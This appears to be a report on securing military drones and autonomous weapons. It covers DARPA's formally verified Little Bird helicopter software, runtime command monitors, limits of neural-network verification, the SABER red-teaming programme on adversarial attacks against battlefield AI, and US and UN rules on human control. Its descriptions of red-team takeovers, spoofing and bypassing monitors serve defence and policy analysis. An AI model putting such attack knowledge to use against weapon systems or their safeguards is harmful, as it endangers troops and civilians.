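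## A helicopter with mathematically verified software

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, has tried to rule out whole classes of software weakness before a red team looks for them. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme rebuilt the software of several vehicles using formal verification. The best known is Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 32 feet long that can fly with or without a pilot.

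### The attacks of 2013 and 2017

In 2013 a red team hired by DARPA attacked the original helicopter and gained enough access to crash it or divert it to any place they chose, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by researchers who worked on the programme. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team got in within an hour because of configuration and memory faults in components from outside suppliers. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune, according to DARPA's case study *HACMS*. They had designed it for safety, which mostly means protection against accidents rather than against failures that an attacker causes on purpose.

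In February 2017 the rebuilt helicopter flew a routine mission around the hills near a Boeing plant in Mesa, Arizona, while two attacks ran on board. One came from malicious camera software and the other from a virus on a USB stick that someone had inserted during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA says there were two test pilots on board rather than one, but either way the programme was confident enough in its software to risk lives on it.

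Both attacks started inside the aircraft, so the flight is evidence that the design can contain an intruder. Evidence about keeping intruders out comes from other tests. DARPA gave the red team six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter, longer than most of the tests GAO examined, and the team could not get in. DARPA then gave the testers control of the camera's part of the mission computer, and they could not get out of it. The testers had all the code and documentation, which answers the usual objection that a real enemy would know more than they did.

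The programme also compared ordinary and verified software on a small quadcopter. Attackers took complete control of the quadcopter in flight when it ran ordinary software. When they repeated the attacks on the verified version, it finished its mission. This is good evidence that the verified software protected the quadcopter, though only against those attacks.

### One route to the flight computer

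The Little Bird has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and flies the aircraft, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as the camera. The original mission software was a single block of 87,000 lines of code running on the Linux operating system. Anyone who broke into one part of it could reach the rest and, from there, get into the flight computer.

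The new design starts with seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls every other program's access to memory and devices. seL4 does little more than divide up memory and processor time and pass messages between programs, so it is small enough for a complete proof.

Boeing's engineers did most of the conversion, in stages. They first put the old software, including Linux, into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on seL4. That alone added no security, because an intruder could still reach everything inside the virtual machine. Next they split the software into compartments with narrow channels between them. They then rewrote the most critical parts, including communications and cryptography, in Ivory, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux, and the designers assumed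 an enemy might already control it.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the resulting design on the quadcopter, whose layout imitates the helicopter's. A radio component passes messages from the ground station to the cryptography component, the only one that holds the keys. This component checks that each message is authentic, much as a MAVLink drone checks a signed command, and passes genuine commands to the flight computer. It also sends reports back to the ground. The camera software can send its data down through the cryptography component but has no channel to the flight computer.

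The designers required four properties of the mission computer:

1. Only correctly authenticated commands from the ground station reach the flight computer.
2. The cryptographic keys do not leak.
3. The mission computer sends the flight computer no additional messages.
4. Untrusted payload software, such as the camera's, cannot influence how the vehicle flies.

All four follow from the layout if the compartments stay isolated and the cryptography component works correctly. The keys stay secret because no other component can read the cryptography component's memory. That component also blocks forged commands and stray messages because it controls the only route to the flight computer. The camera software cannot influence the flight because it can reach the rest of the system only through the same component. The designers therefore had to trust one small component and the kernel, instead of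 87,000 lines of code.

### What the kernel theorems guarantee

A program running on seL4 can use a piece of memory or a message channel only if it holds a capability for it. The kernel keeps each capability as a record of one object and what the program may do with it. The camera software might have a capability to send messages on one channel but none to read the memory where the keys are stored.

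The central proof, of functional correctness, shows that the kernel's code never does anything its specification does not allow. A computer checked every step of this proof. Researchers then used it to prove more specific security theorems.

The theorem on authority concerns what components may do in future. Designers write an access policy, a list of everything each component is allowed to do to the others. If P is that list and A(t) is the set of permissions the components actually hold at time t, then in a suitably configured system

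A(t) ⊆ P for every t

No component can gain a permission that is not on the list, no matter what requests it makes or in what order. An engineer can therefore check the list once, before take-off, instead of trying to imagine every state the system might reach.

Under the integrity theorem, a component cannot modify any data that the policy does not let it modify. For example, the camera software may only send messages to the cryptography component. An intruder who controls the camera software can alter anything in the camera's compartment and put any message in the cryptography component's inbox, but he cannot change the keys or the route.

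A third theorem, on confidentiality, shows that a component cannot learn another's data unless the policy allows that information to flow to it.

None of these theorems ensures that a permitted message is true. On the helicopter, a hijacked camera compartment could still send false data to the mission manager, the component that runs the mission. The mission manager checks the data it receives, but can reject only what it recognises as wrong.

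Scharre warns that a flaw in the software is present in every copy, but the benefit of a proof is shared in the same way, because it covers every aircraft that runs the same software on the same kind of processor. But if one of the proof's assumptions is wrong, it is wrong for all of those aircraft.

### What was proved and what was argued

The proofs cover the kernel's source code and, on one older type of Arm processor, also the binary, the translated program that the processor runs. The engineers' tools also generate a proof that the detailed permissions match the architecture diagram, which matters because a system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. The researchers had proved a precise model of the program that sets up the compartments at start-up, but not yet its code. They had also proved one type of channel correct in the code that carries messages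 between compartments.

An informal argument connected these theorems to the four properties. It is convincing because the diagram is simple and the kernel enforces it, but no computer checked the argument from end to end. The argument also depends on the cryptography component working correctly. Ivory prevents memory errors in that component but not logic errors, so a component that forwarded every command without checking it could still be a valid Ivory program.

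Other parts of the system were less thoroughly verified. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such a proof, because its hardware required it. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The tool that assembled the final software was mostly unverified. The original mission computer had an x86 processor, but the full set of proofs then covered only Arm processors. If the rebuilt helicopter kept the x86 processor, its kernel had the same design but not all the proofs.

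One proof dealt with command authority. The Little Bird uses STANAG 4586, a protocol that lets any compliant ground station control any compliant drone. Stations can have different levels of control, so one may have permission to point the camera but not to change the route. Cofer and colleagues modelled these levels and proved that the helicopter would not act on a message from a station whose level was too low. The proof covered only the design, and engineers still had to make the software match it.

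The project deliberately did not limit what a fully authorised operator could order. Cofer and colleagues thought it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military drone, even if the order would destroy it. This makes sense when a commander needs to crash a drone before the enemy captures it. But the researchers wrote that if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible".

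### DARPA's claim that nobody has hacked it

DARPA's case study claims that "the system has yet to be successfully hacked". Another DARPA paper, *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, goes further and argues that mathematically proving what software does "implies someone cannot hack it".

The red team was more careful. Its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack to a degree rarely seen" even in hardened systems already in service. The team found no memory corruption and no failure of isolation in the formally verified components it assessed. That is a remarkable result for research prototypes, especially compared with the weapons GAO described, but resilience against most forms of attack does not mean the vehicles cannot be hacked.

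DARPA also mentions a "hack the drone" challenge at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, where nobody managed to hack the quadcopter. It doesn't say who tried, how long they had or what access they started with. The result would be strong evidence of security if a well-equipped team had tried for a week, but almost none if a few visitors had tried for an afternoon.

The claim also doesn't cover basic jamming or attempts to overwhelm the radio link with messages. The designers excluded these attacks because nobody can stop an enemy from transmitting, and they required the drone to carry out its lost-link instructions if the link failed. They were open about this limit, but drones in Ukraine face jamming every day.

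The designers also assumed that the cryptography was strong and correctly implemented. If an enemy captured a key, the enemy would have control of the helicopter even though the proof still held.

The confidentiality theorem also excludes timing leaks, though it covers information that passes through the kernel's stored data. When two programs share a processor, one can sometimes infer the other's secrets from how long its own work takes. This matters most if an intruder is already on board and wants the cryptographic keys.

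False satellite signals would not violate any of the four properties either, so such a proof would not have helped the Hornet Mini in the Texas experiment.

According to the published evidence, testers with unusually good access could not take over the rebuilt helicopter by exploiting software faults. This conclusion is narrower than DARPA's claim and much better supported. That level of protection would also have prevented the 2013 takeover.

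### Valid commands that do harm

An authentic, correctly formed command can still wreck a drone, because an action that is safe at one moment of a flight may be disastrous at another. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) call the exploitation of such commands a stealthy attack, and give the example of a disgruntled employee at the ground station. The HACMS design does not stop him, because it checks whether a command is authentic but not whether it is safe at that moment.

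A monitor can do that second check. DATUM, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, examines each command before it reaches the autopilot and rejects any that breaks rules written by engineers. However, an attacker who controls other software on the drone, such as the network software, can route commands around it. Monitoring therefore has to be combined with isolation, which on its own would miss harmful orders from a trusted source.

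Amorim and colleagues used seL4 to separate the network software from the autopilot and placed the monitor on the route between them, so an intruder in the network compartment could not bypass it. The design works with existing ArduPilot and PX4 software, which matters because few people adopted the special autopilot developed under HACMS.

The researchers tested the combination only in simulation. The monitor detected all three kinds of harmful command they tried, but they had chosen these cases in advance and explained how its rules would catch them. The result shows that the rules work, but gives little indication of how many dangerous commands they don't cover. The researchers also sent the harmful commands straight to the monitor, so they did not test whether an intruder could get round it.

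The protection increased the average message delay from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds with ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds with PX4. Even the larger delay is much shorter than a human pilot's reaction time. Memory use rose by about 47 megabytes, which is more likely to be a problem on a very cheap drone.

A monitor also brings back the always/never problem. Amorim and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled operator may need a normally dangerous command to avoid a crash, and that the monitor's rules would block it. Engineers can loosen the rules, but an enemy with a stolen identity could also use each exception. A military user could require a second person to approve an exception, much as with nuclear weapons, but a pilot seconds from a collision would not have time to get approval.

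### From the Little Bird to the Reaper

DARPA says it has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. A follow-on programme called CASE worked on building security into designs from the start. Its successor, PROVERS, aims to create tools for defence engineers who are not experts in formal methods, according to Trustworthy Systems, a research group in Sydney. The shortage of experts is one of the main obstacles. DARPA lists steep training costs and unpolished tools among the drawbacks of the approach.

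The most important military test so far is on the MQ-9 Reaper. In June 2025 the US Air Force agreed to use DARPA's tools on the drone's existing software, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). Such projects should last about 24 months, so results are due around mid-2027. The Air Force hopes to shorten testing, which can take 12 to 18 months for an ordinary software upgrade. It chose the Reaper partly because the technical and cultural obstacles were lower than elsewhere, so success would not show that the tools suit every weapon.

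PROVERS is also working on cooperating drones. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes a test in which unmodified autonomy software from the defence company Collins Aerospace ran on seL4, on a real processor board, during a surveillance mission by several simulated drones. Two of the software's applications had to run elsewhere because they did not fit on a single processor core and seL4's support for several cores was still in development. The test showed that existing autonomy software can work inside a verified compartment, but it did not include a red-team attack.

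In June 2026 the company Proofcraft (2026) completed the main correctness proof for a version of seL4 that handles urgent and less urgent tasks on the same processor. A drone needs this so that its flight controls still get their share of processor time when the camera software is busy. The proof is for RISC-V processors, and Proofcraft is now adapting it to 64-bit Arm under PROVERS. In August the company finished the confidentiality proof for the standard kernel on 64-bit Arm, completing the set of security theorems for a family of processors that many drones use.

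Two of the gaps from the Little Bird remain. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) presents the proof that seL4 can prevent timing leaks as work in progress, dependent on processor makers accepting a new kind of agreement about how their hardware behaves. Sison also describes a long-standing gap between the kernel's proofs and what developers of verified programs need to build on them. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan, a former White House official, describes the general problem as the fact that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability".

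The same summit included a demonstration of seL4 on the Throwbot 3, a small robot that soldiers and police throw into buildings to look around. The makers' partners want to protect its control path and onboard data because people can easily pick the robot up and take it apart. Keeping a key in an isolated compartment makes it harder to steal through other software, but the owner still needs anti-tamper hardware.

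AI may reduce the cost of this work. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn English requirements into formal specifications, which proof tools then used to check the code. Their example was the controller of a baby incubator. At first the model worked for 33 minutes without finishing any specifications. After the team gave it reusable rules drawn from a worked example, it completed every task in the benchmark, including more than 40 specifications. In a further test, it took under 20 minutes to repair its own faulty code until the code passed every check.

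A separate tool rejects code that does not satisfy the specification, which makes using a language model here less risky than it sounds. But the tool cannot check whether the specification matches what the engineers wanted. If a drone is supposed to turn back five minutes after losing contact, and the model writes fifty in the specification, the proof will succeed and the drone will fly on for 45 minutes too long. People still have to read the specifications, and Tahat and colleagues call it "folly" to generate a pile of code that no developer understands.

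### Why proofs do not cover what a camera recognises

A proof needs an exact statement of what the software should do. Engineers can write one for a kernel by specifying every permitted change to memory. To write one for software that recognises tanks, they would have to define, in terms of pixel brightness, which of all possible pictures show a tank, and nobody can do that. Developers therefore train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers until it usually gives the right answer.

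Mathematicians can prove more limited statements about such a network. The most common is that small changes to a particular picture x will not change the answer:

label(x′) = label(x) for every picture x′ within distance ε of x

A proof of this kind covers one picture at a time and does not show whether the network's original answer was right. If the network mistakes a bus for a tank, the proof can only show that the network will keep making that mistake when the picture changes slightly.

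Exact proofs are hard because there are so many cases to check. In a common type of network, each unit either passes on a signal or blocks it, so 300 units have up to 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verification tools can dismiss huge groups of combinations at once, and they have handled experimental networks of about this size that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Those networks take in a few measurements, such as distance and speed, so engineers can also write a meaningful rule for them, for instance never to report a clear path when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

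Image networks are usually far larger, and for these a statistical method called randomised smoothing is more practical. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the network's most frequent answer. If a noisy copy gets that answer with probability p, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, no change smaller than

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the software has to estimate p from a sample.

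Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99. Then r is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in brightness values, and a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over the picture alters each value by 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. A change of the same size could take one colour value in one pixel from 0 to 1, but not two. Mud on a vehicle changes thousands of pixels completely, so the guarantee would not cover it.

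Better tools will allow proofs about larger networks and larger changes, but they won't provide the missing definition of a tank. For now, formal verification is more useful for the software around the network than for the network itself. Designers can put the recognition software in its own compartment, as on the Little Bird, and verify the separate program that enforces the limits on time and area. Even under an authentic order, a recognition error could still lead to an attack on the wrong vehicle within those limits.

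### SABER and the testing of battlefield AI

Developers have to rely on testing for whatever they cannot specify, and very little realistic testing exists for deliberate attacks on military AI. Researchers have known since 2014 that they can manipulate AI by controlling its inputs, but they have mostly shown this in laboratories. The risks to AI on a battlefield "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's page on *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), the agency's programme to measure them.

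DARPA announced the programme in March 2025 in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*. The agency plans to build a red team that specialises in AI and have it attack autonomous vehicles that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the work should take about two years. After four months of planning, the team spends nine months on exercises with unmanned ground vehicles, then repeats the process with drones. The last stage is for writing up methods that other testers can use.

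The programme covers the whole vehicle, not just the neural network. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. The ground vehicles have colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, while the drones have colour and thermal cameras. Testers have to consider effects on several sensors, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). This makes the tests more realistic because deceiving one camera may achieve nothing if the vehicle compares its picture with another sensor's.

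DARPA also intends to give testers different amounts of information about the vehicles and compare the results, which could help settle the argument GAO recorded between weapon programme officials and testers. If attacks succeed only when testers have the design documents, protecting those documents and the hardware is very important. If attacks work almost as well without the documents, secrecy gives little protection and the designers have to change the vehicle.

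No results of the exercises appear to be public. The work seems to be running behind its original timetable, which had it ending around 2027. BAE Systems' $3.9 million contract became public in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract, with field tests still to come. DARPA may also keep the most useful findings secret.

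Even good test results would leave more doubt than a proof. Suppose the red team makes 100 independent attempts to deceive a drone and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 3 percent, 100 attempts would still all fail about one time in 20, so the test could not confidently rule that rate out. In a war with 10,000 attempts, a 3 percent rate would mean 300 deceived drones. An enemy would also drop the methods that failed and repeat the ones that worked, so armed forces would have to keep testing for as long as the drone stayed in service.

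## American and international rules on keeping control of autonomous weapons

In the United States, the duty to test autonomous weapons before they enter service comes mainly from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026.

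The directive tells the armed services how to design, test and approve autonomous weapons, but does not ban them. It is an internal order, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. It also leaves out unarmed vehicles, so it would not have applied to the Sentinel that Iran captured, however valuable its secrets were.

### Protection against tampering, hacking and spoofing

The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required "appropriate" anti-tamper measures and information security, depending on the harm that could follow if the weapon attacked something by mistake or an unauthorised person took control of it. The second version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps this sliding scale. A large armed drone therefore needs stronger protection than a small one that carries a grenade, but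 the directive gives no figures for either. It refers designers to the Pentagon's instructions on cybersecurity and to a military safety standard. A separate policy, CNSSP 28, covers the cybersecurity of unmanned national security systems.

The 2012 version describes the danger as "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version describes it as unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which covers more. When the Texas researchers made the Hornet Mini drop towards the ground, they clearly interfered with its operation, but it is debatable whether its operator had lost control, because he still had a valid command link.

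The 2023 wording is narrower in another respect. It lists jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattacks and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of failure, and tells designers to minimise failures. But it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or things that commanders did not intend to hit, to an acceptable level. An enemy who hijacked an armed drone and landed it on his own airfield would cause no unintended engagement. The 2012 text named loss of control as a separate outcome to minimise. Leaving it out is odd for weapons that an enemy can capture, though the practical difference may be small because other clauses of the 2023 directive still require weapons to resist interference.

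The directive explicitly requires resistance to spoofing only for weapons that use AI. The services must make these weapons resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". An adversarial attack is an input that an enemy has prepared to mislead the software. The directive doesn't specify whether spoofing means false satellite signals, false pictures or both. A weapon with an ordinary autopilot falls under the general clauses on failure, although it may follow a false position just as readily.

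### Limits of time and area, and testing

The 2012 directive required a weapon to complete its attacks within a time that matched its commander's intentions, and the 2023 version added the same requirement for geographic area. A weapon that cannot keep to these limits must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A jammed weapon cannot get that input, so it may continue until it reaches a limit and must then stop. The directive does not specify how designers should allow for errors in the weapon's estimate of its own position.

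Both versions of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons require them to work against "adaptive adversaries", enemies who change their methods when they see how a weapon behaves. In the 2012 version, the Pentagon wrote that testing and training would "ensure" this. The 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work when the enemy takes "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The newer wording is more accurate, because no series of tests can guarantee that a weapon will work against an inventive enemy. But neither version specifies how much confidence is enough, so two officials could disagree about whether the same test results are good enough for a weapon to pass.

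The 2023 version is more specific about procedure. It requires repeated cyber testing however the Pentagon buys the weapon, including through the fast-track route. After a weapon enters service, its owner has to watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, the Pentagon also wants a demonstration that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Quick reprogramming helps when an enemy finds a new way to deceive the weapon, but it also makes the update route a more attractive target, as the break-in at the suppliers of Russia's 1001 drone software illustrates.

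### The missing clause on lost communications

The 2012 directive dealt directly with jamming in a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles, such as the missiles on a Reaper. If communications failed or deteriorated, the weapon was allowed to engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. In Scharre's terms, the rule made such weapons fail-safe.

The 2023 version omits the rule without explanation, possibly because the definitions made it unnecessary. A semi-autonomous weapon is by definition intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, whether or not the link works. A drone designed to choose new targets after losing contact would count as an autonomous weapon under the 2023 directive and would normally need senior approval. Even under the old rule, senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside it.

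Still, the change removed a useful rule. The 2012 rule specified how the weapon had to behave, and a tester could check this by cutting the link. The 2023 definition depends on what the weapon's makers intended. Suppose a programming error makes a drone switch from the vehicle its operator marked to a similar one whenever the video link drops. Nobody intended this, so the drone would still count as semi-autonomous and would need no senior review. The general testing requirements ought to catch the error, but an explicit rule would ensure that testers looked for it. Restoring the rule would not stop the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons, which have a separate approval process.

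### Two senior reviews and a waiver

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. In the first review, the officials check the design and the test plans. In the second, they check that the protections are in place and that the tests covered "possible adversary actions". Lawyers also examine the weapon at each stage.

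An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This stops the Pentagon from using an old approval for a new danger. The rule would cause problems in a war like the one in Ukraine, where both sides keep changing their jamming. If the enemy changed its jamming every three months and the two reviews took a total of nine months, a drone could enter service three changes behind.

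The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, which would cover most drones with terminal guidance of the kind Ukraine uses. The Swedish drone that chose among several vehicles would not be exempt, because under the directive a general type of target, such as a model of tank, is not a "specific target group".

The directive also exempts some supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacking equipment. In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to weapons that defend unmanned vehicles. An operator must be able to stop such a weapon before it does unacceptable damage, but the directive does not specify whether the exemption still applies if jamming cuts the operator off. A drone boat is quite likely to lose its link when it comes under attack.

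The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 version of the directive did not allow a waiver to remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but another part of the directive, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. Any one of four senior officials can now request a waiver, while the 2012 wording seemed to require all three reviewers to ask together. A waiver does not remove the directive's general testing requirements, so it should shorten approval but not testing.

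### The 90-day revision

On 5 June 2026 the president issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, a period that ended on 3 September.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and its interest in adapting commercial or open-source AI. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops and on civilians in countries that host them, and how the Pentagon would stop enemies from manipulating weapons to cause such incidents. He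 also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the organisation developing these weapons had any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June.

It is unclear whether Hegseth replied or whether the Pentagon has issued a revised directive. Until a new text is public, the 2023 version remains the best guide to American policy, though parts of it may be out of date.

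In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Even a small change of wording could matter a great deal, because the definitions determine which weapons senior officials have to review. For example, if the Pentagon treated a type of tank as a specific target group, a drone that hunted for such tanks by itself could be classed as semi-autonomous and skip both reviews.

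### Faster fielding or slower review

The war in Ukraine is the best argument for approving new weapons quickly. While a new drone waits for approval, soldiers have to fight with older weapons, which may be easier to jam and may require them to stay closer to the enemy, so delay also causes casualties. The directive takes this into account, stating that minimising failures does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Early use also reveals faults that no test range would, which is useful if troops report them and engineers can correct them.

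Gallego urges caution both because autonomous weapons could hit the wrong people and because the United States depends on allies for bases and for permission to fly through their airspace. If an American weapon killed civilians in a host country, that country might withdraw its permission, so an enemy would have a reason to cause such an incident deliberately. His letter gives no example of an enemy trying this, but the fall of Latvia's prime minister after the crash in Rēzekne makes the concern plausible, even if nobody sent those drones there on purpose.

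Waiting for a signature does not make a weapon safer, so the Pentagon could set the three officials a deadline or let one approval cover a stated range of enemy countermeasures. Shortening the tests in which a red team attacks the weapon is much riskier, especially if the services will buy thousands of identical copies. These tests matter more when a weapon uses commercial or open-source AI, because an enemy can obtain and study the same software, though outside researchers can also find and report its faults.

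The directive may also be a smaller obstacle than its critics think. An army that needs drones quickly can start with semi-autonomous ones, which don't need the senior reviews, and accept a slower process for weapons that choose their own targets. This compromise is less attractive if the enemy jams the link before an operator can mark a target.

### The Senate committee's draft bill

Five days after the president's memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law. The Pentagon could then no longer abolish the reviews by itself. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

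The draft requires that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its operation. The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Some of these requirements came from a bill that Senator Mark Kelly had introduced with a member of the House. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his provision as keeping lethal force under human authority. The draft also forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting.

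The requirement for fail-safe manual control is hard to apply to a jammed drone. A spare ground station was enough to recover the Fire Scout, but nobody can take manual control of a drone that receives nothing. Read literally, the requirement would exclude every weapon that flies without a command link. A more practical rule would require manual control while the link works and, when it fails, a preset response such as ending the mission after a set time.

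An enemy can also attack the means of intervention, for example by forging a stop order that could halt a whole fleet at the start of a battle. Stop orders therefore need authentication as strong as that for attack orders. Giving more people the authentication key makes it more likely that someone can stop the weapon in an emergency, but also that the enemy will steal the key.

The most useful proposal may be a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Suppose a fault affects one flight in 5,000 and each unit makes 500 flights a year. Any one unit has about a 10 percent chance of seeing the fault in a year, and would probably dismiss it as bad luck if it did. Forty units make 20,000 flights a year, so a shared record should contain about four cases, enough for someone to start looking for a common cause. The record could also help reveal attacks. The operators in GAO's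 report who dismissed unexplained crashes would have found a sudden cluster across several units harder to ignore. The record would work only if units reported honestly, so the services should not punish crews for admitting a near miss.

The committee draft would make the Pentagon's test office responsible for checking that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The draft will not become law unless the Senate and House pass the same text and the president signs it. It is unclear which of these provisions have survived since June.

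The committee also recommended creating a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced his own version, Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up a component of it. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin work by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, but the memo says the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. A single headquarters could manage keys and collect incident reports for every service, but if it also bought the same drone for all of them, Scharre's warning about identical weapons would apply.

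### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that already restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members agreed on 11 guiding principles for autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorists will obtain the weapons. The principles are not binding, and this one is very weak because a government could comply by discussing the risks without changing anything.

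The talks later produced more detailed language in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the convention's group of governmental experts, but the draft does not mention hacking or spoofing. It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. One could argue that this covers a weapon that an enemy can easily divert, because its owner cannot predict where it will strike, but a government could object that the draft does not state this.

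The draft is more specific about limits. States should restrict what types of targets a weapon can attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. They should also ensure that it cannot change the main terms of its mission without a human. Under another measure, people should be able to deactivate a weapon in good time "and/or" the weapon should have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a jammed drone that nobody can recall could still meet the standard if it shuts itself down after an hour.

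Some governments wanted the draft to go further. Before the group's March 2026 session, participants complained that it had dropped earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to the *CCW Report* by Reaching Critical Will, an organisation that follows disarmament talks. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls that report heavily watered down, so the provisional draft may overstate what governments were willing to accept.

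### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led a campaign for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

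Løvold, a critic of the outcome, says the proposal weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The meeting was closed, so these details come from participants, but other reports agree on the result.

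The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia said that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty.

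Russia's legal argument is partly right, because the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon. But, as most governments at the conference argued, those laws were written without automated targeting in mind. They contain no rules on how quickly an operator must be able to stop a drone or what the drone should do when it loses contact.

A treaty would probably add little protection against hijacking, because every army already has a strong interest in keeping its weapons out of enemy hands. It could do more for civilians and neighbouring countries. An army gains less from making its long-range drones shut down after they stray over a border, and a mistaken shutdown could harm its own mission. A shared rule would make it easier for governments to accept that risk, provided they trusted their enemies to accept it too.

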